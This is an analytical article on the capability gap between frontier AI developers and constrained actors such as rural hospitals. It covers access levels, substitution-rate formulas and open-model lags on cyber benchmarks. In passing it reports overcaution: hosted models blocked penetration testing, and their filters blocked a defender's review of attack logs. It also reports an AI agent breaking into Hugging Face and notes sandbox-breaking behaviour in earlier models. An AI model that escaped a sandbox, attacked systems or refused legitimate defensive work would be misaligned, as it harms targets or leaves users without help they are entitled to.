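# The capability moat: measuring the gap between privileged and resource-constrained actors, and whether restriction preserves it

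## Who has frontier capability and who is kept from it

A capability moat is the difference between what a privileged actor and a resource-constrained actor can do at a given time. The term is used in arguments about powerful AI models, mostly about whether developers should keep them from the public. People who favour restriction often defend it as a way to preserve such a gap, as Commey observed in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of when to release or withhold an AI model.

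Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, so the label moves on as better models arrive. Only a few companies build them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as one reason for governments to concentrate on the frontier, since the law can keep track of a handful of firms fairly easily. Another reason is that a much wider range of people will soon be able to do what only frontier models can do today, and some of those people mean harm.

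Many frontier capabilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or for harm, which is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) traces a model's risk back to its capabilities. Software security is the clearest case. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended. Attackers and maintainers both have to find the vulnerability first. The attacker then writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), while the maintainer writes a patch and gets people to install it. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities therefore helps both.

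Defensive and offensive uses of these models overlap. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. Mozilla has spent the year using successive Claude models to harden its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Cleaveland's *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) reports that when UC Berkeley researchers had an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, attack 898 known vulnerabilities, it exploited 157 of them. The overlap extends beyond finding flaws. Penetration testing, in which a firm has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses, is ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic's public model blocks it as high-risk.

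### Four levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Four are enough to show who is kept out: access only within the developer, access for selected partners, access for anyone who signs up, and open weights.

At the first level, only the developer's own staff can use the model. In the extreme case, Solaiman pointed out, people outside a small group do not know the model exists.

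At the second, the developer picks or vets the users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it offered through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By June 2026 the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Organisations doing security or biomedical work can now apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2.

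The third level is open to anyone with an account. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. A set of safeguards separates them. When automatic filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers instead, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains. A subscriber can therefore be at the frontier for physics and well behind it for writing exploits while using the same product, so access has to be assessed task by task.

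At the fourth level, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone may then download, run and modify the model. Such a model is called "open weights" whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after making the model available on its own servers.

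The sharpest break is between the third level and the fourth. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can check who users are, limit how much they use, watch for abuse and cut them off (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). Users have to hand over sensitive data, and the provider may change the model without notice. Someone who runs open weights on their own hardware keeps their data, controls which version they use and works unmonitored. They can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

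Among the four levels, greater openness does not always mean that more people can use a model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model that is available and one that people can actually use. By their estimate, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips for Kimi K3. A clinic can pay to use Fable right away but has no prospect of running Kimi K3 in its own building, though it might rent time on someone else's copy. Smaller open models need much less hardware. One version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, needs only 16 GB of memory.

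Developers cannot always keep a model at the level of access they choose. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers first and intended to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after twelve days.

An incident in July 2026 involved three of the four levels. An AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI's investigation later identified the main driver as IM1, a research model that existed only inside OpenAI and that the company had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's response team first tried to use commercial hosted models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands and so looked like an attack to a filter. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2,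 an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. In this case, a restriction aimed at attackers blocked a defender, but Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison and that nothing in the accounts implies that publishing IM1 would have prevented the break-in.

### Four kinds of actor

Commey's study usefully distinguishes four kinds of actor. The developer already has the model and decides who else gets it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, want the capability for attack and have the means to pursue a substitute if they cannot get the original. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or obtain a comparable foreign model. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, firms and institutions that protect their own systems. Their variety helps because each knows its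 own code and equipment better than a central team does. Opportunistic attackers act only when access is cheap and easy. Most of them do nothing without it, which is the best argument for restriction that this grouping offers.

Two of the four can count as privileged. The developer is privileged because it holds the capability. A foreign intelligence service may lack the capability and be on nobody's list of partners, but it is still privileged if it has good ways to get an equivalent. A restriction can keep a hospital well behind Anthropic, as intended, and also keep it well behind the intelligence service, which nobody intended. Some defenders are privileged too. Mozilla, which works closely with Anthropic, is in a very different position from a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library.

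A resource-constrained actor is one that lacks the money, compute, skill or standing to obtain the capability while it is restricted. Such actors often deserve sympathy, as rural hospitals do. The American Hospital Association (2025) says that limited technology, staff and money hold back these hospitals' defences. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape* (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025) describes them as a prime target. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *AHA backs bill to boost rural hospital cybersecurity workforce*, executives said that hackers had turned to rural hospitals as larger health systems strengthened their defences.

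But the definition fits casual criminals just as well. "Script kiddies", as security people call them, run attack tools written by others and could not write their own. They too lack money, skill and standing, and no developer will put them on a partner list. The Cipher Brief's 2026 opinion piece *Anthropic Mythos* predicted that tools once limited to nation-states would reach them within a year.

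If a small hospital's remote log-in software has an undiscovered flaw, and only a model's developer and its partners can use a model able to find it, neither the hospital's one IT employee nor a casual criminal will find it. If the developer then publishes the weights and both can run them, the gap to the frontier narrows equally for both. But the criminal needs only one hospital that has not yet fixed the flaw, while the hospital has to run the scan, work out which findings are real, decide what to fix first, and install the fix without interrupting care. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports that Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast listed much the same tasks to a panel in June 2026 and said that many organisations cannot manage them. Cleaveland, writing about dentists, schools and rural water utilities,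 doubts that free tools would help them much without people on hand. She cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone.

On those assumptions, the gap has narrowed and the hospital is worse off. If criminals already had something nearly as good, though, publication would add little to their side and might add a lot to the hospital's. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks made roughly this case when Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public. He argued that a capability only 200 organisations have hardly helps the industry, while general access lets defenders work at the attackers' speed. The hospital might also gain without using the model, if a partner with access finds the flaw, the vendor ships a fix and somebody at the hospital installs it. More generally, Commey argues that a narrower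 moat can coexist with higher total risk, because release raises what everyone can do, including attackers.

### How "moat" came to mean a gap in capability

The term "moat" comes from investing, where Warren Buffett compared a good business to a castle with a moat that keeps competitors from mounting a serious challenge. The moat might be size, which lowers costs, or patents, a high cost of entry, or a well-known brand. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, quotes Buffett's 1999 advice to look for a company's competitive advantage and "above all, the durability of that advantage," so a lead that rivals will erase next year would not count as a moat.

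The word "moat" became common in AI in the spring of 2023, when Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. Patel and Ahmad published the leaked text as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Sernau based his argument on the month after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, when outsiders got it running on a laptop and were adapting it for a few hundred dollars or less. He thought that Google's models were still slightly better but the gap was closing fast, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

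That last prediction has not come true, as Anthropic's price list shows. Some of the evidence was also thin. One open model's supposed parity with Google's chatbot Bard rested on grades given by another AI model, a method that Sernau called suspect. But the memo matters to the history of the word "moat" because it contained both a business claim, that Google could not keep its customers, and a capability claim, that people with very little money could now do much of what Google could do.

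Writers gradually came to use "moat" mainly for the second claim. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it for the enormous cost of training a frontier model, a moat that disappears once somebody reaches the frontier without spending that much. The paper is still partly about what AI companies are worth, but the barrier is now to having the capability at all. Commey's "capability moat" drops competition from the meaning. The hospital and the casual criminal are both outside the moat, and neither is trying to take Anthropic's customers. A developer can have either kind of moat without the other. A company with a famous brand may keep its customers long after others have matched its technology, and a laboratory may be far ahead of everyone with a model it never sells.

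A capability moat also differs from Buffett's in that it need not last. It is a gap on a particular date, and a wide gap may nearly close within a few months. We therefore need to ask how large the gap is, for a given task and between which actors. We also need to ask whether restriction keeps the gap open, or whether the gap would have stayed open, or closed, at much the same pace without restriction.

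## Defining the capability moat and calculating it

To put a number on the gap, we need to know what each actor can do on a given date. Commey, who gave the term its formula in July 2026, writes the moat at time t as

M(t) = C_F(t) − C_W(t)

where C_F is what the frontier or privileged actor can do and C_W is what the constrained one can do. That only restates the definition in symbols. The hard part is working out C for somebody who cannot get the model and who may or may not have found another way to do the job.

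Commey's model of the moat is simple. At time zero, a developer restricts its model, and everyone outside starts looking for a substitute, meaning another way to do the specific task that the restricted model would have done. An actor gains nothing until it finds a substitute, and then gains q, the model's usefulness for that task, measured in any suitable unit, such as flaws found per month. The expected gain at time t is therefore q multiplied by the probability that the actor has a substitute by then.

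### The chance of having a substitute

Each group of actors has a constant substitution rate, λ (lambda), the chance per year that an actor without a substitute obtains one. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for distributed defenders. No public evidence settles either rate.

A rate of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of defenders have a substitute after a year. The rate applies at every moment to whoever is still without one, and that pool keeps shrinking. In a single week the chance is about 0.70/52, or 1.3%. If N is the probability of still having nothing, then N falls at a speed of λN, and the only curve that starts at 1 and does this is exp(−λt). The probability of having a substitute by time t is what remains:

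P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

For defenders, this comes to 50% after one year and 75% after two, compared with 61% and 85% for adversaries. The average wait is 1/λ, which is about 1.43 years for defenders and 1.05 for adversaries, a difference of four and a half months.

The wait ends only when the actor can use the substitute. A hospital that has downloaded an open model but has nothing to run it on is still waiting. If an actor has several independent routes, their rates add up, because the first one to succeed ends the wait. An intelligence service with a rate of 0.5 for theft, 0.3 for building its own model and 0.15 for waiting on a foreign release would have a total rate of 0.95.

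### A gap that opens and then closes

Call the faster group's rate λ1 and the slower group's λ2, and suppose that the capability is equally useful to both. The expected moat between them is q times the difference between their probabilities, which simplifies to

M(t) = q × [exp(−λ2·t) − exp(−λ1·t)]

With Commey's rates, the gap between adversaries and defenders develops as follows.

| Years of restriction | Chance that adversaries have a substitute | Chance that defenders have one | Expected moat |
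|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 30% | 0.08q |
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 0.11q |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 0.10q |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 0.06q |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 0.02q |

There is no gap on the first day because neither group has anything. Adversaries then pull ahead, and defenders catch up later because most adversaries already have what they wanted.

The moat is widest at the moment when both groups are gaining at the same speed. The faster group's probability rises at λ1·exp(−λ1·t) and the slower group's at λ2·exp(−λ2·t). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the date of the peak:

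t* = ln(λ1/λ2) / (λ1 − λ2)

For 0.95 and 0.70 that is 0.305/0.25, or about 1.22 years, when the moat stands at 0.112q.

The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If one group is twice as fast as the other, the peak is 0.25q. If it is four times as fast, the peak is 0.47q. Doubling both rates leaves the height unchanged but brings the peak forward from 1.22 years to 0.61. So a new route that speeds everyone up in proportion makes the peak arrive and pass sooner without lowering it.

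The moat can also favour defenders. In one of Commey's test cases, the defenders' rate is 1.5 and the adversaries' is 0.2, so after a year 78% of defenders have a substitute, compared with 18% of adversaries. Defenders are then 0.60q ahead, which is roughly the situation people have in mind when they defend restriction as a way to gain time. Commey's main sensitivity test varies the adversaries' rate from 0.3 to 3 times the defenders'. Across that range, the peak ranges from a defenders' lead of 0.42q to an adversaries' lead of 0.38q. The arithmetic therefore does not establish which side restriction favours, and a reader who finds 0.95 and 0.70 implausible can reverse them.

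### When one side has the model, or the other never will

So far both groups started with nothing. But the developer has the model from the first day. The formula covers this case if we set the developer's probability to 1. (The results that follow are further calculations from the formula, not Commey's own.) The developer's lead over an outside group is then

M(t) = q × exp(−λt)

where λ is the outsiders' rate. This moat starts at its full width and only shrinks. It halves every ln 2/λ years, which for defenders at 0.70 is almost exactly one year and for adversaries at 0.95 is just under nine months.

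After one year the developer is 0.50q ahead of the defenders and 0.39q ahead of the adversaries, so the adversaries lead the defenders by the 0.11q in the table. Both of the developer's leads come from the same restriction, but quoting only its lead over "everyone else" hides the fact that the restriction has held the defenders back further. It therefore matters a good deal which privileged actor a claim about the moat refers to. At these rates, the developer's lead over a hospital after one year is more than four times an intelligence service's lead over the same hospital.

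At the other extreme, the constrained actor may have no route (λ = 0). Its probability then stays at zero, and the developer's lead stays at q permanently. A sophisticated adversary's lead over this actor starts at zero and grows towards q, reaching 0.61q after one year and 0.94q after three. Commey puts opportunistic attackers close to the λ = 0 case.

A rate of exactly zero is a strong assumption, because it requires that nobody ever publishes anything as good. A small rate is more believable and makes little practical difference. At 0.05 a year, the developer's lead takes almost fourteen years to halve, much longer than models at GPT-4's level have existed, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

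### Counting early access for more

Measuring the moat on a single date leaves out how long each side has had the capability. Commey's Proposition 1 instead adds up the moat over the whole period, using a discount rate, ρ (rho), to give more weight to the near future. At the illustrative rate of 0.35 a year, capability a year from now counts for about 70% as much as capability today.

Suppose that an actor obtains its substitute at time T and keeps it. Its discounted time with the capability is exp(−ρT)/ρ. We do not know T, but for a constant rate the average of exp(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). The actor's expected exposure, as Commey calls it, is therefore

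A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

An actor that had the model from the first day would score 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Adversaries score 2.09 and defenders 1.90. The adversaries' advantage is 0.18 of a discounted year, or a little over two months.

The condition for an adversary advantage is simple. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) always rises with λ, so adversaries come out ahead if and only if their rate is higher than the defenders'. Commey's name for this is access inversion. Changing the discount rate changes the size of the advantage but never its direction. With no discounting at all it would be 0.38 of a year, which is just the difference between the two average waits. (An advantage in access is still some way from a verdict on the policy, which also depends on what each side does with the capability.)

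The condition is simple because the rates are constant. If defenders were quicker in the first few months and adversaries were quicker afterwards, the same facts could favour defenders at a high discount rate and adversaries at a low one.

### Changing rates and shared events

A constant rate implies that an actor who has been trying for three years is no closer to success than one who started this morning. That may be about right for some routes, since a leak can happen on any day. It is clearly wrong for others, because the work gets cheaper over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). It should therefore get easier each year for an actor to build its own substitute.

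Commey suggests extending the model with the Weibull distribution, which allows a rate to rise or fall over time. If the average waits stay at 1.05 and 1.43 years but each rate climbs steadily from zero, the moat is smaller in the first months. It peaks at about 0.22q, twice the original height, after 1.37 years, and falls to 0.03q by the end of the third year, about half the figure in the table. I would not put much weight on either curve. The same average waits can produce quite different moats, so we can't work out how wide the gap gets from the average waits alone.

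Rates can also jump. Moonshot announced in advance when it would publish Kimi K3's weights. For someone who needed them and had the hardware ready, the chance of getting them stayed near zero for eleven days, then became almost certain on the twelfth.

Events of that kind reach many actors on the same day, which conflicts with another assumption, that the two groups find substitutes independently. For example, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, several kinds of actor gained access to a capable model at once, regardless of what American laboratories did with theirs.

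A shared event does not change the expected moat, which is a difference between two averages and is the same whether or not the groups' outcomes are correlated. It does change how often one side has a substitute and the other does not. Consider one adversary and one hospital a year into the restriction. If they search independently, there is a 30% chance that only the adversary has a substitute, a 19% chance that only the hospital does, and otherwise both or neither do. If a rate of 0.5 in each one's total instead comes from the same foreign releases, the first two chances drop to 18% and 7%. The expected moat is 0.11q in both cases, but the hospital faces a better-equipped attacker much less often when the releases are shared.

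The average doesn't provide enough information if a large gap is disproportionately dangerous, as Commey's own harm function assumes.

### Substitutes that do part of the job

In the model, an actor either has an adequate substitute or has nothing, but real substitutes vary in quality and are better at some tasks than at others. Commey notes that a model might replace the restricted one for finding vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network unaided or getting patches installed. On its *Open-weight models* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open models four months behind the best closed ones overall in May 2026 and six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October. The different dates may explain some of that difference, but there is no reason to expect the lag to be the same for every task.

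If a substitute does 80% of what the restricted model does, the developer's lead can never fall below 0.2q. After three years, its lead over the defenders would be 0.30q, compared with 0.12q if substitutes were perfect. The gap between adversaries and defenders would be a fifth smaller at every date than with perfect substitutes, because the substitute that one group has and the other lacks is worth less. It would therefore matter less which outsiders get substitutes first.

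Equal usefulness is a further simplification, and possibly the least realistic one. A security agency with a list of targets and a staff of engineers will get more from a vulnerability-finding model than a hospital with one IT employee. Commey also points out that generating candidate attacks is often cheaper than validating every patch. If usefulness differs, the moat becomes

M(t) = q1 × [1 − exp(−λ1·t)] − q2 × [1 − exp(−λ2·t)]

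and in the long run it settles at q1 − q2 instead of zero. One of Commey's test cases sets the adversary's usefulness at 5 and the defender's at 1. Restriction or no restriction, that pair ends up 4 apart, because access was only part of what separated them. It would be a mistake to credit the restriction with preserving this remaining gap, or to expect that publishing the weights would remove it.

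### A frontier that moves

The most serious limitation of Commey's formula is that it follows a single model. The capability everyone is trying to match stays fixed from the first day, so the gap must eventually close unless some actor has no route to that capability. The formula leaves out the next model, which the developer is training in the meantime.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score, which we can use to track the gap between open-weight and closed models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it scored 150.0, about 5 points ahead of the best open-weight model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that scored 144.8. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that passed GPT-5 with a score of 151.0. But the best closed model by then scored 158.6, so the gap was between 7 and 8 points, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened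 it to more than 10. Kimi K3 narrowed it to about 5 points in July. The best open-weight score had risen by more than 12 points in under a year, but the gap was the same as before.

Each of these scores is uncertain by two or three points either way, so the ups and downs deserve little attention. There is better evidence that the gap has persisted. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. The scores exclude models that developers keep to themselves, such as the IM1 of the Hugging Face incident, so the developers' own lead was probably larger.

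The capability gap between a follower and the leader depends on the follower's delay and on how fast the leader improves. Since September 2024, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6 arrived eight and a half months after GPT-5, and at that pace the delay amounts to a gap of about 10 points. Among earlier models, which did not reason at length before answering, the frontier advanced by only 6 points a year, so the same delay would have produced a gap of about 4 points, less than half as large.

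Economists worked out the general version of this long ago. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated farmers took up new techniques sooner, and what that was worth to an economy. In one of their two models, the best available technology, T, grows at a constant rate g. The technology in actual use, A, improves by a fixed fraction c of the distance still to cover:

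dA/dt = c × (T − A)

The gap shrinks to zero if T stands still, as in Commey's formula. If T keeps growing, the follower gains quickly while it is far behind and more slowly as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Eventually it improves only as fast as the frontier, and the gap stops closing. At that point the gap, as a share of the follower's level, is g/c. If the frontier grows 10% a year and the follower closes a quarter of the gap each year, the frontier settles at 40% above the follower.

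We can similarly extend Commey's model, keeping its rates. Suppose the developer releases one restricted model a year, each adds a further q, and outsiders have to find a substitute for each one. Defenders wait 1.43 years on average, so at any time they lack about 1.43q of capability, while adversaries lack about 1.05q. The gap between them is 0.38q, more than three times the peak for a single model, and it doubles with two new models a year. These figures are probably too high, since a substitute for the newest model will usually replace the older ones as well. Even with that correction, the gap is permanent, whereas the gap from a single model fades within a few years.

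This makes the evidence on restriction harder to interpret. A gap might persist because restriction is slowing the followers down (a low c in Nelson and Phelps's terms), or equally because g is high and the leaders would have stayed ahead without restriction. We can't tell which from the size of the gap. We would need to know how quickly followers match a fixed capability, and whether they take longer when somebody restricts it.

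Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of improvements in chips and training methods. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance. Capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead. In practice, they add, the leaders may pull further away, because they have been raising their spending faster than others and can keep some of their technical advances secret.

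Tasks with a ceiling are an exception. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of money can buy much of a lead over them. Many security tasks also have a ceiling if we define them narrowly enough. Once a model can find the flaw in the hospital's remote log-in software, a better model can't improve on that result, and the moat for that flaw closes as fast as people obtain a model good enough to find it. The ceiling for software security as a whole is much further off, because better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

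## Measuring the gap between restricted and open models

Researchers compare the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. They use the difference as a proxy for the gap between a developer with a frontier model and an outsider who has only open-weight models. Nobody directly measures what particular actors, such as a hospital or an intelligence service, can do with AI.

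### Points, months and dollars

The simplest measure is the difference in scores on the same test on the same day. In late July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's capability index with 162.5 points and Kimi K3 led the open-weight models with 157.3, a gap of 5.2 points. This figure is precise but hard to act on, because few people know what difference in practical ability five points on a composite index represent.

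A release-date lag is easier to grasp. It is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model to perform as well. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which scored slightly higher, on 27 July, so the lag was a little under six months.

The frontier's slope connects the two measures:

score difference = slope × lag

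At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 1.2 points a month, so Kimi K3's 5.2-point gap converts to 4.4 months, over a month less than the calendar figure. The formula is exact only if the frontier rises in a straight line, but it rises in steps, and no closed model had set a record since 9 June. By late July the frontier was more than a point below its trend line. Measured from that line, Kimi K3 was about five and a half months behind, close to the calendar figure.

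The third measure, the cost of equal performance, is what each side pays for the same result. To convert it into time, we need a different slope, the rate at which the price of a fixed result falls. The cost of training the image classifier that Pilz and colleagues tracked fell by a factor of almost four each year. If the price of a relevant task fell as fast, an actor who could afford only a quarter of today's price would wait about a year, during which the frontier would advance by 14 points. Prices for other tasks may fall faster or slower, so this only illustrates the method.

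### What Epoch AI's general index shows

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). At times there was no gap. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

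In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag since January at four months and the score gap at 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. I would not conclude that open models had fallen further behind, because the new lag lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the two estimates cover different periods and average the lag differently.

The May figures do not fit the 14-points-a-year trend. At that pace, four months of progress would be 4.7 points, not 8, and an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

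Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI defined catching up. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model could pass while probably being worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months, which converts to 7 points. That is at the edge of the interval for the score gap, and the frontier's uneven progress could easily explain the remaining difference.

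Six months is the better estimate of how long open models take to match a closed one. Four months is closer to the shortest plausible time, which may be what a cautious defender wants to know.

The October 2025 figures have the same problem, only worse. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored a point lower. Sudden jumps in the frontier also matter more here. The release of o1-mini raised the frontier by nearly 7 points in a day, and DeepSeek's R1 passed it a little over four months later. For much of that time the gap was 7 points or more, whereas with a steady rise of 14 points a year, a lag of that length would have meant a gap of only 5 points.

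### Tests of hacking skill

An average over many subjects may hide a longer or shorter lag in the one that matters. Cybersecurity has the best separate measurements, partly because governments run their own tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first public comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first of the study's two parts consists of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, figuring out how compiled programs work, and cryptography. The tasks range from eighteen that need a technical background but little security experience to eight that need more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five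 months.

The second part tests whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself in a simulated network. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even at release. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

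Together the two parts give the headline lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI found in earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

Once an open model can do the work, it may well cost less to run. At list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. For a fairer comparison, AISI also measured costs on only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An outsider who waits for the open model may therefore be able to run far more attempts on the same budget than an early user of the closed one could.

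A lag of four to seven months can still mean a very large difference in current ability, as the evaluation of Kimi K3 showed later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model shortly before Moonshot published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a vulnerability and must develop an exploit, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

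In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the full attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs ten runs per success on average, and one that succeeds seven times in ten needs about 1.4, so the weaker model matches the stronger one's cost per success only if each run costs a seventh as much. On a real network, each of its nine failures could also set off an alarm, but the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

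The lag looked short because we can calculate it only for levels that an open model has already reached. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. No open model had matched them by July, so the average did not include this lag, which was still growing. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

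In the Kimi K3 test, UK AISI / CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares an outsider using Kimi K3 with the developer of an American model, or a partner with few limits on access, using that model. An ordinary subscriber to an American model might get more help from Kimi K3, because the American model's filters would block requests for exploits.

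### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. On a test using vulnerabilities in browser engines, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, since it sells closed models and had predicted that others would soon match Mythos Preview. But CAISI, which sells no models, also placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

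Epoch AI found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI's four months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked the model first among open-weight models on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with a score that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Since both organizations looked at the same model, the difference must come from their choice of tests or how they decide that two models are equally capable, rather than from the release of a newer model.

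### Autonomy at each level of access

Benchmarks use prepared targets, so a high score does not prove that anyone has used the model successfully on real software. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence of actual use. Its map, current to 7 November 2026, covers four tasks: finding a vulnerability, confirming it is real, writing a patch, and checking that the patch works. For each task, it records the most any system has demonstrated at each of four levels of access, from use inside a laboratory to open weights.

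Autonomy runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works on them over long periods. The important threshold is A4, where the system completes the task on a given target without human intervention. A separate scale measures how often the results are correct. A system is "capable" if most of its results are correct and "expert" if they are correct as often as a human expert's. If nobody has published a rate for human experts, "expert" means correct about nine times in ten.

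AI agents searched and scored more than 50,000 sources, and two authors then reviewed each of the 128 dated steps in the map. In their first check, the authors agreed with the agents on only 10 of 16 autonomy levels, so they tightened the scoring rules. After that, they agreed with the agents on 15 of 16.

The table shows two gaps in months, both measured from the first system to reach A4, regardless of who had access to it. One gap is to the first A4 system that anyone could sign up for, and the other is to the first with open weights.

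| Task at A4 | Capable: sign-up | Capable: open weights | Expert: sign-up | Expert: open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerability | 5.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Confirm it | 2.3 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Write a patch | 0.2 | 9.5* | not yet shown | not yet shown |
| Check a patch | 6.4 | 11.8* | not yet shown | not yet shown |

*From benchmarks or inference, without direct evidence on real software.

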